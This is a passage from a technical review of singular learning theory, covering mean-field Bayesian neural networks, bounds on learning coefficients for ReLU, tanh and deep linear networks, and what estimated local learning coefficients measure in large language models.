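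*Beyond NNGP* (2026) proves a corresponding result for the outputs of deeper networks at a fixed set of inputs. When the exponent of the likelihood grows in proportion to the width, the probability of an output decays exponentially with the width, and its decay rate under the posterior is its decay rate under the prior plus the loss, up to a constant.

### A convex problem with one solution

The loss of a neural network is not a convex function of its weights, but the output is linear in μ. Any loss that is convex in the output is therefore convex in μ. The divergence KL(μ|p_0) is strictly convex, so there is at most one minimizer. Moving a little of μ to weights θ changes the squared loss in proportion to

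Ψ(θ; μ) = (1/n) Σ (f(x_i) − y_i) h(θ, x_i),

and setting the total change to zero gives

μ(θ) ∝ p_0(θ) exp(−β Ψ(θ; μ)).

This is a Gibbs distribution for one neuron. It is self-consistent, because Ψ depends on the output f, which depends on μ.

*A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Mei, Montanari and Nguyen, 2018) proves that the minimizer exists, is unique and has this form for squared loss with a quadratic penalty on the weights. It also proves that noisy gradient descent on fresh examples comes close to the lowest regularised loss at low temperature. The number of steps needed does not depend on N, but the proof suggests it can grow exponentially with D. *Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics and Energy Landscape of Neural Networks* (2019) extends the results to general convex losses and priors.

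When noisy gradient descent uses the full training set and small steps, its long-run distribution is the exact posterior. With infinitely many neurons, it becomes mean-field Langevin dynamics, in which each neuron follows the gradient of Ψ, with weight decay and random noise. *Convex Analysis of the Mean Field Langevin Dynamics* (2022) gives a convergence rate based on a log-Sobolev inequality, the earlier condition for fast sampling. Nitanda (2024), in *Improved Particle Approximation Error for Mean Field Neural Networks*, credits that work and Chizat (2022) with proving that the excess free energy decays exponentially in time.

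The minimizer also gives the scale-dependent coefficient λ(n). With D fixed and n growing, sampling noise changes the complexity term by less than order N, so we can replace the sample loss with the population loss K(μ). Differentiating the minimum with respect to log n gives λ(n) ≈ nK(μ). The minimizer is unique at every β, so it changes continuously and λ(n)/N cannot jump in this limit. The jumps in the previous section occurred when the number of inputs also grew.

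### A linear network

Suppose h(θ, x) = θ·x, the prior on θ is a standard Gaussian in D dimensions, and the inputs are standard Gaussian. The data come from y = θ*·x plus noise of variance 1. Only the mean m of μ affects the output. Among distributions with mean m, the Gaussian with mean m and variance 1 has the smallest divergence from the prior, |m|²/2. The problem becomes

min over m of (β/2)|m − θ*|² + ½|m|²,

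and the solution is m = βθ*/(1 + β). All the neurons shift towards the teacher by the same amount, and their spread does not change.

The network is also an ordinary ridge regression on m with prior variance 1/N, so we can check the result. For n much larger than D, the expected complexity term is

(N/2)|θ*|² β/(1 + β) + (D/2)[log(1 + β) − β/(1 + β)].

The first term is N times the minimum above. The second term does not grow with N when β is fixed. The table uses D = 10, N = 10,000 and |θ*| = 1, so d is 100,000.

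| n | β | First term (nats) | Second term (nats) | λ(n) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^4 | 1 | 2,500 | 1 | 1,251 |
| 10^6 | 100 | 4,950 | 18 | 54 |
| 10^8 | 10^4 | 5,000 | 41 | 5.5 |

The learning coefficient λ is D/2 = 5, because the data constrain only the D coordinates of m. At n = 10,000, λ(n) is 250 times larger. At n = 10^8, λ(n) has almost reached λ, but λ log n accounts for only 92 of the roughly 5,040 nats in the complexity term. The logarithm comes entirely from the second term, which the minimization leaves out.

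The 5,000 nats come from an unsuitable prior. Under this prior the mean m has a typical length of only √(D/N) = 0.03, whereas the teacher has length 1. A teacher drawn from the prior would contribute a few nats to the free energy at β = 1. Most of the earlier teacher–student models were Bayes-optimal and did not have the larger contribution.

### Errors at finite width

For squared loss with noise variance 1, one can bound the error of the free-energy formula from both sides. The free energy is the minimum, over all joint distributions of the N neurons, of n times the expected loss plus the divergence from the prior. Drawing the neurons independently from the best μ gives an upper bound. Their average output has variance at most R²/N, where R² bounds the mean square output of one neuron, so the expected loss is at most R²/(2N) above L_n(μ). For the lower bound, replace any joint distribution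 with the average distribution of its neurons. By convexity, this raises neither the loss nor the divergence per neuron. Therefore

0 ≤ F_n − N min[…] ≤ (n/N) R²/2.

Nitanda proved this bound for the free energy per neuron, using a different method that covers a wider class of losses. With 10,000 neurons, a million observations and R = 1, the error is at most 50 nats. The bound is of order N when n is of order N², so the formula is informative when n is well below N².

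Earlier error bounds contained the inverse of the log-Sobolev constant, and this inverse can grow exponentially with β. Nitanda, Lee and colleagues (2025) removed that factor in *Propagation of Chaos for Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics*, keeping the error of order 1/N per neuron throughout training. The constant still controls the time to reach the posterior. For a standard Gaussian prior, their lower bound on the constant is exp(−R′²β² − 4R′β), where R′ limits how strongly a neuron's weights can affect the loss. With R′ = 1, this is e^(−5) at β = 1 and e^(−140) at β = 10. The bound may be very pessimistic, but at low temperature it is too small to give a useful sampling time. *Uniform-in-N log-Sobolev inequality for the mean-field Langevin dynamics with convex energy* (2024) shows that, at fixed temperature, the constant need not worsen as N grows.

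The neurons are also nearly independent under the exact posterior. Ren and Wang (2024), in *Size of chaos for Gibbs measures of mean field interacting diffusions*, proved that the joint distribution of k neurons has a divergence of order k²/N² from that of k independent draws from μ. A bound on all N neurons together would give only the weaker rate k/N. In the linear example, corresponding weights of two neurons have a correlation of about −β/((1 + β)N), which is −0.00005 at β = 1 and N = 10,000, and squaring this correlation gives the 1/N² rate. But the constant in Ren and Wang's bound can grow like the 19th power of the interaction strength between neurons.

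The sharp rate has been only partly proved for the training process. *Sharp propagation of chaos for mean field Langevin dynamics, control, and games* (2026) proves it at all times, but under a different kind of convexity from the one that applies to neural networks, which it leaves for later work. *Uniform-in-Time Weak Propagation-of-Chaos in Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) bounds the finite-width error at all times for noiseless training, which does not sample the posterior.

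### Why the neurons learn features

In the Gaussian process limit, the output is the sum of h over the neurons, divided by √N instead of N. To change the output by a fixed amount, each neuron has to shift by only about 1/√N. The divergence is then of order 1/N per neuron, and a typical neuron's weights keep their prior distribution. When the sum is divided by N, each neuron has to shift by an amount that does not vanish as N grows.

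The cost of this shift shows how features can help. Let h = a φ(w·x) with a standard Gaussian prior on a, and let f be the vector of desired outputs at a fixed set of inputs. If the input weights have distribution ν, the cheapest way to produce f is to shift the mean of each output weight by an amount that depends on w. The total cost per neuron is

KL(ν|prior on w) + ½ fᵀ K_ν⁻¹ f,

where K_ν is the matrix of averages of φ(w·x)φ(w·x′) over ν. If ν stays at the prior, only the second term remains, which is the usual kernel penalty. By changing ν, the network pays for a kernel better suited to the task. This allows far more than the one scalar per layer of kernel renormalization. *Beyond NNGP* derives the cost for deeper networks in the same two steps, using a kernel that itself has a cost.

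Göring, Nam and colleagues (2025), in *A simple mean field model of feature learning*, sampled networks of 512 rectified linear units that learned the parity of a few input bits. The units' alignment with the target stayed near zero until a critical number of examples, then rose abruptly, leaving a few units strongly aligned and most close to the prior. They divide the likelihood by the number of examples, so the noise level, not n/N, sets the temperature in their model. Their first theory, which treats all units as draws from one distribution, predicted the onset fairly well but greatly underestimated the later improvement. Giving each input coordinate its own adjustable prior variance largely corrected the underestimate.

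They describe the onset as a phase transition at finite width. Ren and Wang point out that convexity rules out phase transitions in the limit considered here. The alignment can still rise steeply with β, especially when there are many inputs.

### Many observations per neuron

Watanabe's λ describes the limit of large n at fixed N, so in the mean-field formula it would have to appear in the limit β → ∞. Suppose the teacher is a single neuron, a_* φ(w_*·x), with D − 1 input weights and a smooth φ, and the student has standard Gaussian priors on all its weights.

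One inexpensive way to imitate the teacher is to use only a fraction p of the neurons. Spread their input weights around w_* with standard deviation σ, and centre their output weights at a_*/p. Leave the other neurons at the prior, where their outputs average to zero. Since the divergence is convex, the cost per neuron is at most

a_*²/(2p) + p[|w_*|²/2 + (D − 1) log(1/σ)].

For small σ, the best p reduces this to |a_*| √(|w_*|² + 2(D − 1) log(1/σ)). The spread in the input weights changes the output by order σ² and the population loss by order σ⁴, so σ = β^(−1/4) keeps βK bounded. The minimum is therefore at most

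constant + |a_*| √(|w_*|² + ½(D − 1) log β).

The complexity term divided by N grows no faster than the square root of log β, so its average slope against log n tends to zero. With |a_*| = |w_*| = 1 and ten input weights, raising β from 10^4 to 10^8 raises the square-root term from 6.9 to 9.6 nats per neuron. Over the same range, (d/2) log n would rise by 51 nats per neuron. The fraction p falls from 15% to 10%, so fewer neurons can specialise as the amount of data grows.

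This bound follows from the mean-field formula but does not appear in any of the works above. If one could exchange the limits, the bound would imply that λ grows more slowly than N for a teacher with few neurons. But the finite-width error bound grows in proportion to n/N, much faster than log n, so it does not justify the exchange.

Vaintrob and Hänni (2026), in *Width-Robust Learnability in Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks*, study the reduced entropy, which is the limit of −(1/N) log v(ε) as N → ∞, where v(ε) is the prior probability that the mean squared error is at most ε. The definition of λ uses the same kind of probability but keeps N fixed and lets ε go to zero. They consider inputs with ±1 coordinates and networks of any fixed depth. A family of targets is learnable from polynomially many samples at infinite width exactly when networks of polynomial width can compute it to vanishing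 error. Both conditions are equivalent to a polynomial bound on the reduced entropy.

One half of the proof replaces each teacher neuron with many noisy copies, much like the construction above. The other half keeps a polynomial number of neurons from an infinitely wide network and preserves the important directions of their activity. It replaces the remaining directions with fresh noise from the prior, which barely changes the output at any input. Since these bounds ignore polynomial factors, they do not determine how the reduced entropy depends on log(1/ε). With finitely many inputs, the reduced entropy may not grow at all as ε → 0. When K is invertible, the kernel penalty ½ fᵀK⁻¹f is finite and limits the penalty per neuron at every accuracy.

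Other work on low temperatures studies the solution itself. *Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics and Energy Landscape of Neural Networks* proves that the regularised problem approaches the unregularised one as the noise vanishes. *Mean-field Analysis of Piecewise Linear Solutions for Wide ReLU Networks* (2021) keeps the weight penalty fixed while the entropy term vanishes. In the Bayesian limit, both shrink together. In an example with two data points, the function learned at low temperature is not a straight line between them. No published work appears to derive λ from the low-temperature limit.

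Such a derivation would need the corrections that do not grow with N. Under a Gaussian approximation to the fluctuations around the minimizer, the first correction appears to be ½ log det(I + βC), where C is the covariance of a single neuron's outputs across inputs. In the linear example, C has D nonzero eigenvalues, and this term gives the (D/2) log n. With a nonlinear φ and continuous inputs, the correction can instead grow like a power of β, as it did for power-law spectra. Watanabe's logarithm would then appear only when n is so large that the expansion in 1/N no longer holds.

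## Learning coefficients that stay bounded as networks grow

Watanabe's formula could still hold for overparameterized networks if λ depended on the true distribution and not on network size. Adding parameters would then leave λ log n unchanged, and it might not matter that d exceeds n. For networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs) that learn from a small teacher, λ has an upper bound that depends only on the teacher. However, the proof adds a constant to λ log n, and with a million parameters that constant can be over a thousand times larger.

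### A ReLU network larger than its teacher

Nagayasu and Watanabe study data that come from a ReLU teacher network plus standard Gaussian noise. The student has at least as many layers as the teacher and at least as many units in each, and any extra layers are at least as wide as the teacher's last hidden layer. They prove that

E[F_n] ≤ nS + λ_ReLU log n + C,

where C does not depend on n. If the inputs are bounded or nonnegative, λ_ReLU is half the number of weights and biases in the teacher. For other inputs there is an extra term: half the number of surplus units in the student's first hidden layer, times the number of teacher units in the next layer.

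For example, a teacher with 10 inputs, two hidden layers of 5 units each and one output has 91 parameters. A student with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each has 1,013,001. With nonnegative inputs, λ_ReLU is 45.5, whereas d/2 is about 506,500. With unbounded inputs, λ_ReLU grows with the width, but at 2,533 it is still far below d/2.

The proof starts from the volume bound and restricts the integral to a region where 5 units in each hidden layer of the student copy the teacher, with every weight and bias within n^(−1/2) of the teacher's value. A ReLU never enlarges the difference between two inputs, so the output error is also of order n^(−1/2), and the population loss K is of order 1/n. The integral over this region is therefore at least a constant times the region's prior probability.

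The surplus units have negative incoming weights and biases. ReLU outputs are never negative, so a surplus unit that receives them outputs exactly zero, and its outgoing weights can take any value. If the student has surplus layers, positive weights and biases keep the copied units active, so these layers act linearly and the output layer can undo their effect. All these weights range over intervals that do not shrink as n grows. Only the intervals for the 91 copied parameters shrink, and each multiplies the volume by n^(−1/2), which gives the exponent 91/2.

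The first hidden layer is an exception because it receives the raw inputs, which can be negative. If the inputs are also unbounded, any unit with nonzero weights is active for some input. The surplus units' outgoing weights to the copied units must then be within n^(−1/2) of zero, which produces the extra term.

The counting rule behind this proof applies more generally. If fixing d_1 parameters makes the model exactly right for all nearby values of the others, λ is at most d_1/2 (Kurumadani, 2024, *Real Log Canonical Thresholds at Non-singular Points*, restating Watanabe). *Free energy of Bayesian Convolutional Neural Network with Skip Connection* (2023) finds that extra layers leave the free energy bound of a convolutional network unchanged if skip connections carry signals past them, but not otherwise.

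Nagayasu and Watanabe add that the same inequality holds without an exact teacher if some ReLU network approximates the truth with a divergence that vanishes faster than 1/n. For real data, the smallest such network may have to grow with n, in which case λ_ReLU grows too, much as λ(n) did for power-law spectra.

### The constant C

C includes the negative log of the prior probability that the surplus weights fall in their intervals. If the prior is independent and symmetric around zero, each weight whose sign the proof fixes adds at least log 2, or 0.69 nats, to C. The example has 1,006,940 such weights, so C is at least about 698,000 nats, while λ_ReLU log n is only 419 nats at n = 10,000.

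A much cruder bound is tighter here. Using the prior itself as the density ρ in the proof of the volume bound shows that the complexity term is at most n times the average of K under the prior. If the teacher's outputs and the student's outputs under the prior both have mean square 1, and the student's outputs average to zero, this bound is n nats for any d. At n = 10,000, C is about 70 times as large. Nagayasu and Watanabe's bound improves on the cruder one only once n reaches about 0.7d, so it is uninformative when d is much larger than n.

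The true free energy need not be large, because much of C comes from using an unnecessarily small region. With nonnegative inputs, the surplus units in the first hidden layer are already off, so their weights to the surplus units in the second can have either sign. Only 16,915 signs then matter, and they contribute 11,700 nats. This contribution grows with the width of the network rather than with the number of weights, which is roughly the width squared. Vaintrob and Hänni's noisy copies of a small teacher scale the same way, with each neuron adding a fixed amount at a given accuracy.

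The copied weights also contribute to C. If the prior variance in the later layers is 1/1,000, to match the width, a teacher weight of size 1 lies 32 standard deviations from zero and adds about 500 nats to C. Rescaling the units reduces this contribution, but it still grows with the width. The free energy at fixed n, however, stays finite even at infinite width under width-scaled priors. So in a wide enough network, most of the evidence comes from parameters that spread the teacher's function over many units, and the region in the proof contributes almost nothing.

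Watanabe proves another inequality that holds for every n and d in *A Statistical Difference between Single-Layer Learning and Hierarchical Learning* (2026). If a network's input weights are drawn from the prior and fixed, and only the output weights are learned, then by Jensen's inequality the free energy averaged over these draws is at least that of the full network. With Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior on the output weights, each fixed-weight model is a ridge regression whose evidence can be computed exactly, so the average gives an upper bound on the full network's free energy with no unknown constants.

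A small teacher can also help in classification. According to Vaintrob and Hänni, *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (2024) shows that random networks that fit the training data typically generalize if a narrow teacher produced the labels. Redundant parameters give simple functions more prior probability, even when the prior on the parameters looks flat.

### Adding layers to a linear network

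Aoyagi's formula for products of several matrices gives λ for deep linear networks from the layer widths and the rank of the true matrix. Only the widths of the narrowest layers affect λ, so widening a layer that is already wide enough does not change it. *Geometry of fibers of the multiplication map of deep linear neural networks* (2024) points out that the formula assumes the true function is linear and the network can represent it.

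Suppose every layer, including the input and output, has 100 units, and the true matrix is zero. The last column of the table gives the value of the fixed-dimension formula at n = 1,000,000, without its bounded remainder.

| Weight matrices | Parameters d | λ | Multiplicity m | λ log n − (m − 1) log log n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 1 | 69,078 |
| 2 | 20,000 | 3,750 | 1 | 51,808 |
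| 10 | 100,000 | 2,750 | 1 | 37,993 |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | 2,525 | 1 | 34,884 |
| 1,000 | 10,000,000 | 2,525 | 90,001 | −201,437 |

The learning coefficient λ falls with depth and then stays at 2,525 however many layers are added, so it remains bounded as d grows. Aoyagi concludes that the expected complexity term also decreases with depth, which would help explain why deep networks work well.

That conclusion compares only the leading terms. Since the expected complexity term cannot be negative, the remainder with 1,000 matrices must be at least 201,437 nats. A network of width 1 shows where such remainders come from. Its loss is proportional to w_1² w_2² ⋯ w_d², as in the earlier example, where the constant grew like d log d while λ stayed at ½.

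Aoyagi extends the formula to ReLU networks with one hidden layer. The network is linear across inputs that activate the same hidden units, so the learning coefficient is a sum of linear-network coefficients, one for each group of hidden units. Units that are off for every input contribute nothing to the sum. The remainder is again an O_p(1) term whose dependence on d is unknown.

### Adding smooth units

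With tanh units, λ can grow without limit as the network gets wider, even if the true function is zero. A tanh unit contributes nothing only if its output weight or all its input weights are exactly zero, whereas a ReLU unit can be off for a whole range of weights. Tanh units can also cancel each other, but only for special combinations of weights. For a network with one input, one output and H hidden units, Watanabe quotes an exact formula for λ that gives approximately √H/2. With 10,000 units, λ is about 50, which is far below d/2 = 10,000 but still increases with H.

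*Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) derives a bound on 2λ for general analytic activation functions and describes it as a shopping problem. The items are combinations of output weights that the data could determine, and each belongs to a term in the Taylor series of the activation function. The surplus units contribute the number of items that can be selected, taking those from the lowest-degree terms first and allowing fractions. The degrees of the selected items can add up to at most the number of input weights of the surplus units, and the number of items can't exceed the number of output weights of those units. The teacher's own units contribute all their weights.

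The Taylor series of tanh has terms of degree 1, 3, 5 and so on. With one input and one output there is one term of each degree, so the degrees of the first k terms add up to k². With 10,000 hidden units, this sum can go up to 10,000, which allows 100 terms. The bound is then λ = 50 when the true function is zero, which matches the exact value. With more inputs the bound can be too high. For two 100 × 100 linear layers and a true function of zero, it gives 5,000 instead of 3,750.

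Having many inputs weakens the benefit of surplus units. For M inputs, Watanabe's bound on λ grows like H^(M/(M+1)), which is nearly proportional to H when M is large. For 100 inputs, 100 outputs and 10,000 hidden units, Watanabe calculates a bound of 13,737, compared with 500,000 if the input weights are fixed. But the formula requires H to be extremely large for the number of inputs, and 10,000 hidden units are too few, since 100 inputs have 171,700 distinct products of three inputs. Kurumadani's bound and the bound from which Watanabe derived the formula both give 170,000 when evaluated directly at this size, still well below d/2 = 1,000,000. Both results apply as n goes to infinity at a fixed width, and they do not determine the constant term.

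### Hessian rank and covering numbers

Muta and Imaizumi connect the local learning coefficient to complexity measures that do not depend on Bayesian inference. Their first theorem is the earlier bound, which says that the Hessian's rank r is at most twice this coefficient. To prove it, they choose coordinates in which the loss is |u|² plus a nonnegative function of the remaining coordinates, where u has r components. Dropping that function cannot raise the coefficient, and |u|² alone has coefficient r/2, so the coefficient of the full loss is at least r/2.

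This inequality contains no constant, so it holds for every d. Its two sides differ because of terms that the Hessian does not include. In one of their examples, the model is a product of two matrices with 3 inputs, 10 outputs, inner dimension 2 and true rank 1. At one minimum, the Hessian's rank is 12 but twice the learning coefficient is 14.

The second theorem concerns a covering number, which is how many functions it takes to approximate every function in a set to within a distance τ. The set contains the loss functions of all parameters within a distance δ of a best parameter w_0. If λ is the local learning coefficient at w_0, the covering number is at most

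(1 + 2L/(τ − Cδ²))^(2λ), provided that τ > Cδ²,

where L and C are new constants. The cutoff Cδ² is necessary because directions that are flat to second order can still change the loss by an amount of order δ². The theorem does not say how many functions are needed at a finer resolution, which is where a true dimension would show up.

The learning coefficient λ also enters the bound only indirectly, because the proof first derives the bound with the Hessian's rank as the exponent and then replaces the rank with the larger 2λ. For the tanh network with 10,000 units and a true function of zero, the Hessian is zero when all weights are zero, so the proof needs only one function there, even though 2λ is 100.

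The constants can depend on d even though d does not appear in the covering bound. L increases with the gradient of the loss and C with its second derivatives, both of which can grow as a network gains parameters. The distance δ must also be small enough to control higher derivatives. Muta and Imaizumi use the covering number to derive a bound on the gap between test and training loss. This bound contains the term 96√(2λLB/n), where B is the largest possible loss. Even with L = B = 1 and 2λ = 100, the term falls below 1 only when n exceeds 921,600.

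The gap bound applies only to parameters within δ of a w_0 chosen before seeing the data. In the student with a million weights and prior variance 1/1,000, a typical prior draw is at a distance of at least 32 from any fixed parameter. When n is far below d, the posterior stays close to the prior in most directions, so nearly all of its draws fall outside the small ball of radius δ around w_0.

Muta and Imaizumi also assume that the loss is analytic, which excludes ReLU networks. In their experiments with small networks of GELU units, a smooth alternative to ReLUs, twice the estimated coefficient was roughly an upper bound on the number of large Hessian eigenvalues. The results for ReLU networks did not clearly support the inequality.

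## What estimated learning coefficients measure in large networks

Nobody can calculate the learning coefficient λ for a transformer, so researchers estimate it by sampling parameters near a trained network. They use the resulting number, λ̂, as an estimate of λ, as a measure of complexity at the given sample size, and as a predictor of generalization. There is good evidence that λ̂ estimates λ in deep linear networks, but for nonlinear networks it is better understood as a finite-scale quantity like λ(n), the slope of the complexity term.

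### From a tempered posterior to λ̂

A tempered posterior raises the likelihood to a power β, the inverse temperature, before applying Bayes' rule. Write E_β for an average over this posterior. The derivative of minus the log of its normalising constant with respect to β is E_β[nL_n(w)], so

F_n = ∫ E_β[nL_n(w)] dβ, with β running from 0 to 1.

The free energy is the average of E_β[nL_n] over all β between 0 and 1, so E_β[nL_n] equals the free energy at some β in that range. For fixed d and large n, E_β[nL_n] is approximately nL_n(w_0) + λ/β, which matches the leading terms of the free energy when β = 1/log n. Watanabe's criterion WBIC is the value of E_β[nL_n] at this β. Computing it takes only one sampling run, whereas computing the average takes a run at every β.

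Lau and colleagues adapt WBIC to a single trained parameter w*. They multiply the tempered likelihood by exp(−γ|w − w*|²/2), which keeps the samples near w*, and define

λ̂ = nβ (E[L_n(w)] − L_n(w*)), with β = 1/log n.

The estimate is large if typical samples near w* have a much higher loss than w* itself.

The samples come from stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). Each step moves the parameters slightly down the gradient of the loss, pulls them back towards w*, and adds Gaussian noise. The gradient is computed on a small random batch of data, so a step takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step. Using small batches also means that SGLD is no longer guaranteed to sample from the correct distribution.

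Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, explain that if the sampler's steps are too small or too few, it does not explore far enough and λ̂ comes out too low. Steps that are too large cause numerical errors that push λ̂ up. Furman and Lau recommend sampling until the loss stops rising, since even a slow upward drift can mean that λ̂ is much too low.

On a small ReLU network with 100 to 100,000 observations, SGLD gave nearly the same estimates as a slower method that uses the full dataset and corrects its numerical errors. This is evidence that SGLD samples accurately there, but it cannot show that λ̂ equals λ, because λ is unknown for that network.

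### The sample size that λ̂ probes

The derivative of the volume bound −log ∫ exp(−nK) φ dw with respect to log n is n times the average of K under the weight exp(−nK)φ. If we replace the sample loss with the population loss and treat the Gaussian around w* as the prior, λ̂ is exactly this derivative at a sample size of nβ. With a million observations and β = 1/log n, nβ is about 72,000.

The strength γ of the pull towards w* matters too. For a quadratic loss, a direction with curvature s adds

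½ · nβs / (nβs + γ)

to λ̂. The sum over all directions is half of MacKay's effective dimension with cut-off γ/(nβ).

In the earlier Gaussian example with a million parameters and 10,000 observations, λ̂ is 26 when γ = 1. By comparison, λ(n) is 39 or 78, depending on the truth, and λ is 500,000. Raising γ to 100 reduces λ̂ to 2.3 with the same model and data. So λ̂ is much closer to λ(n) than to λ here, but it equals neither, and it depends on γ, which the analyst chooses.

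### Deep linear networks

Aoyagi's formula gives λ for deep linear networks, so these networks are the main test of whether λ̂ can recover λ. Furman and Lau generated networks with random depths and widths and up to 100 million parameters. They drew the weights from a standard Gaussian and, with probability ½, reduced each matrix to a random lower rank. The estimates were close to the formula's values across several orders of magnitude. They remained accurate when the sampler started from a minimum found by gradient descent instead of from the true parameter.

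The formula gives the smallest local learning coefficient over all the best parameters, whereas λ̂ refers to only one of them. The comparison therefore assumes that the two values are close, which Furman and Lau expected but could not be certain of.

Deep linear networks are also a favourable case because the data depend on the weights only through one matrix, so the loss has finitely many relevant directions. The weights have variance 1 and are not scaled down for width, which makes the signal very strong. Under similar conditions in matrix factorization, λ(n) was already close to λ, so an estimator of either quantity would pass this test. Furman and Lau say that accuracy in nonlinear networks cannot be verified until mathematicians derive more exact values of λ.

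### A tanh network that learns zero

*Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it*, an online essay about singular learning theory (SLT), argues that λ̂ usually has little to do with singularities. Its example is a network with 128 tanh units, one input and no biases:

f(x) = Σ a_i tanh(b_i x).

The input x is a standard Gaussian, and the true function is zero. The network has 256 parameters, and its loss has a singularity at the origin.

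The argument expands f in Hermite polynomials, so the population loss is proportional to the sum of the squared coefficients. Only odd degrees appear because tanh is an odd function. For input weights of size 1, the squared coefficient of degree k falls roughly like e^(−π√k). The degree-k component therefore affects the posterior only when n exceeds about e^(π√k).

At n = 10^6, this leaves about ten odd modes. If each visible mode adds ½, λ̂ is about (log n)²/(4π²), or 4.8 at this n, and the complexity term grows like (log n)³. The essay's argument cannot prove the quadratic law, because it depends on the assumption that the modes are unrelated. In a sampling experiment, λ̂ grew roughly in proportion to (log n)², but sampling at low temperatures is unreliable, according to the essay.

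The growth must eventually stop at λ, which the essay gives as 64. If all the output weights a_i are zero, the output is zero for any input weights, so the best parameters include a surface on which 128 coordinates are fixed. By this count, 128 odd modes would have to become visible for the growth to reach λ, which requires n ≈ e^(π√255), or about 6 × 10^21.

### Correcting the example

In a comment on the essay, Benjamin Gerraty pointed out that λ is much smaller than 64. Fixing 128 coordinates gives only an upper bound. Near the origin the input weights can shrink too, and then the output weights need not be so close to zero. The exact formula, due to Aoyagi and Watanabe, is

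λ = (H + i² + i)/(4i + 2),

where H is the number of hidden units and i is the whole part of √H. For H = 128, i is 11 and λ = 260/46 = 5.65.

The allocation rule that Kurumadani uses gives the same number. Of the 128 units available, the first eleven odd powers use 1 + 3 + … + 21 = 121. The remaining 7 cover 7/23 of the twelfth power, so 2λ = 11 + 7/23.

Only twelve modes now have to become visible. The twelfth has degree 23, so the limit by the essay's counting is n ≈ e^(π√23), or about 3.5 million. If that were right, the example would be much less convincing, because many real datasets are larger.

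But the modes are closely related, which raises the estimate again. Suppose the input weights lie between −1 and 1 and the output weights have standard Gaussian priors. An odd polynomial in b of degree 21, with coefficients that depend on x, approximates tanh(bx) with a mean squared error over x of at most about 3 × 10^(−11). The combined output of all 128 units therefore lies in a space spanned by eleven functions of x, apart from a remainder with a variance of about 4 × 10^(−9). A twelfth direction cannot matter until n reaches a few hundred million, and the true threshold is probably higher because other approximations to tanh converge faster than polynomials.

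The same calculation with eight polynomials shows that the slope of the volume bound is at most 4.2 at n = 10^6. It also shows that, for input weights in this range, the slope grows no faster than order (log n)^(3/2), so the quadratic law cannot continue indefinitely. The two powers would be hard to tell apart over the range of a sampling experiment.

A network can have a visible twelfth direction and still be outside the regime that λ describes. The value 5.65 comes from parameters whose input weights all shrink together, roughly like n^(−1/46). The calculation of λ counts powers of b, which is accurate only if the power series of tanh(bx) converges at the inputs that contribute most. This requires |bx| < π/2 at those inputs. The term of degree 23 gets most of its mean square from inputs near √46 ≈ 6.8, so b must be below about 0.23, and n^(−1/46) falls to 0.23 only when n is near 10^29.

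| Condition for reaching the limit | Approximate n |
|---|---|
| 128 unrelated modes visible (λ = 64, incorrect) | 6 × 10^21 |
| 12 unrelated modes visible (λ = 5.65) | 3.5 × 10^6 |
| 12 independent directions visible, allowing for overlap between modes | above 3 × 10^8 |
| Input weights small enough for the power counting behind λ | 10^29 |

These rough estimates ignore constants, but they suggest that the essay is right about the amount of data, though not for the reason it gives. The huge gap between λ̂ and λ disappears, because the slope at a million observations is at most 4.2 and the limit is 5.65 instead of 64. The slope might even pass through 5.65 long before the limiting regime begins, in which case a match between λ̂ and λ would be a coincidence.

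The essay also claims that its conclusion holds for other analytic activation functions and more complicated data. Gerraty objects that in linear networks, and in some ReLU networks, λ does not depend on the width once the network is wide enough, so the amount of data needed to reach the limit may not depend on the width either. The essay exempts symmetric tasks on linear networks, shallow quadratic networks, and models with around 20 parameters. The matrix models above support the first exemption. Tanh is harder because its power series has infinitely many terms, so some weaker mode always remains undetected.

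### The learning coefficient of an effective loss

According to the essay, λ̂ still measures the size of the low-loss region at a finite scale, and this size governs Bayesian generalization. The essay's only objection is to the claim that a singularity determines the value of λ̂. Small Hessian eigenvalues, weak modes and singularities can all enlarge the region, and λ̂ does not distinguish between them.

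Chen and Murfet (2025) had already developed a related view for language models in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*. They represent the probabilities of continuations given contexts as a linear map. The singular value decomposition of this map splits it into modes, each linking a pattern of contexts to a pattern of continuations. Dropping the small modes leaves what they call the effective true distribution.

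They prove that λ̂ is insensitive to modes below a threshold, under assumptions about how weakly the network's gradients respond to those modes. In practice, λ̂ therefore describes the loss for the effective distribution instead of the true one. The inverse temperature sets this threshold, and larger values of nβ make λ̂ sensitive to smaller modes. This could also explain why sampling gives stable estimates around a trained parameter that is not an exact minimum of the population loss, since the parameter may be close to a minimum of the effective loss.

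The tanh network shows how this fits with the essay's objection. If we keep only its first j odd modes, the truncated loss has a learning coefficient of exactly j/2, for any j up to 11. An estimate near 2 could therefore be accurate for the four-mode loss, even though λ for the full loss is 5.65. But the appropriate truncation changes with n and β, so each scale has a different coefficient. In this sense an effective learning coefficient is closer to λ(n) than to λ.

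### Compressing language models

The largest empirical study, *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, covers the Pythia language models, which have 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. It rounded each model's weights to a limited number of evenly spaced values and found the smallest number of values that kept the increase in loss below 0.5. Across each model's training checkpoints, this number rose almost linearly with λ̂. The linear fits explained at least 98% of the variance, but they excluded some checkpoints.

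Other kinds of compression gave weaker results. When the researchers replaced weight matrices with low-rank approximations, models with a higher λ̂ were mostly harder to compress, but the relationship levelled off late in training for the largest model. Adding noise of the same size to every weight produced a more complicated pattern. Removing attention heads at random changed the loss too irregularly to compare with λ̂.

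In the theory behind the experiment, if the low-loss region has volume ε^λ, then keeping the increase in loss below ε takes about (λ/d) log₂(1/ε) bits per parameter, plus a constant that the formula leaves out. At ε = 0.5 the formula gives λ/d bits. With nβ set to 30 in the experiment, λ̂ was 30 times the average rise in loss. A rise of 10 nats, which is more than enough to make a trained model no better than guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens, would give λ̂ = 300. For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the formula at ε = 0.5 would then give less than a ten-millionth of a bit per parameter.

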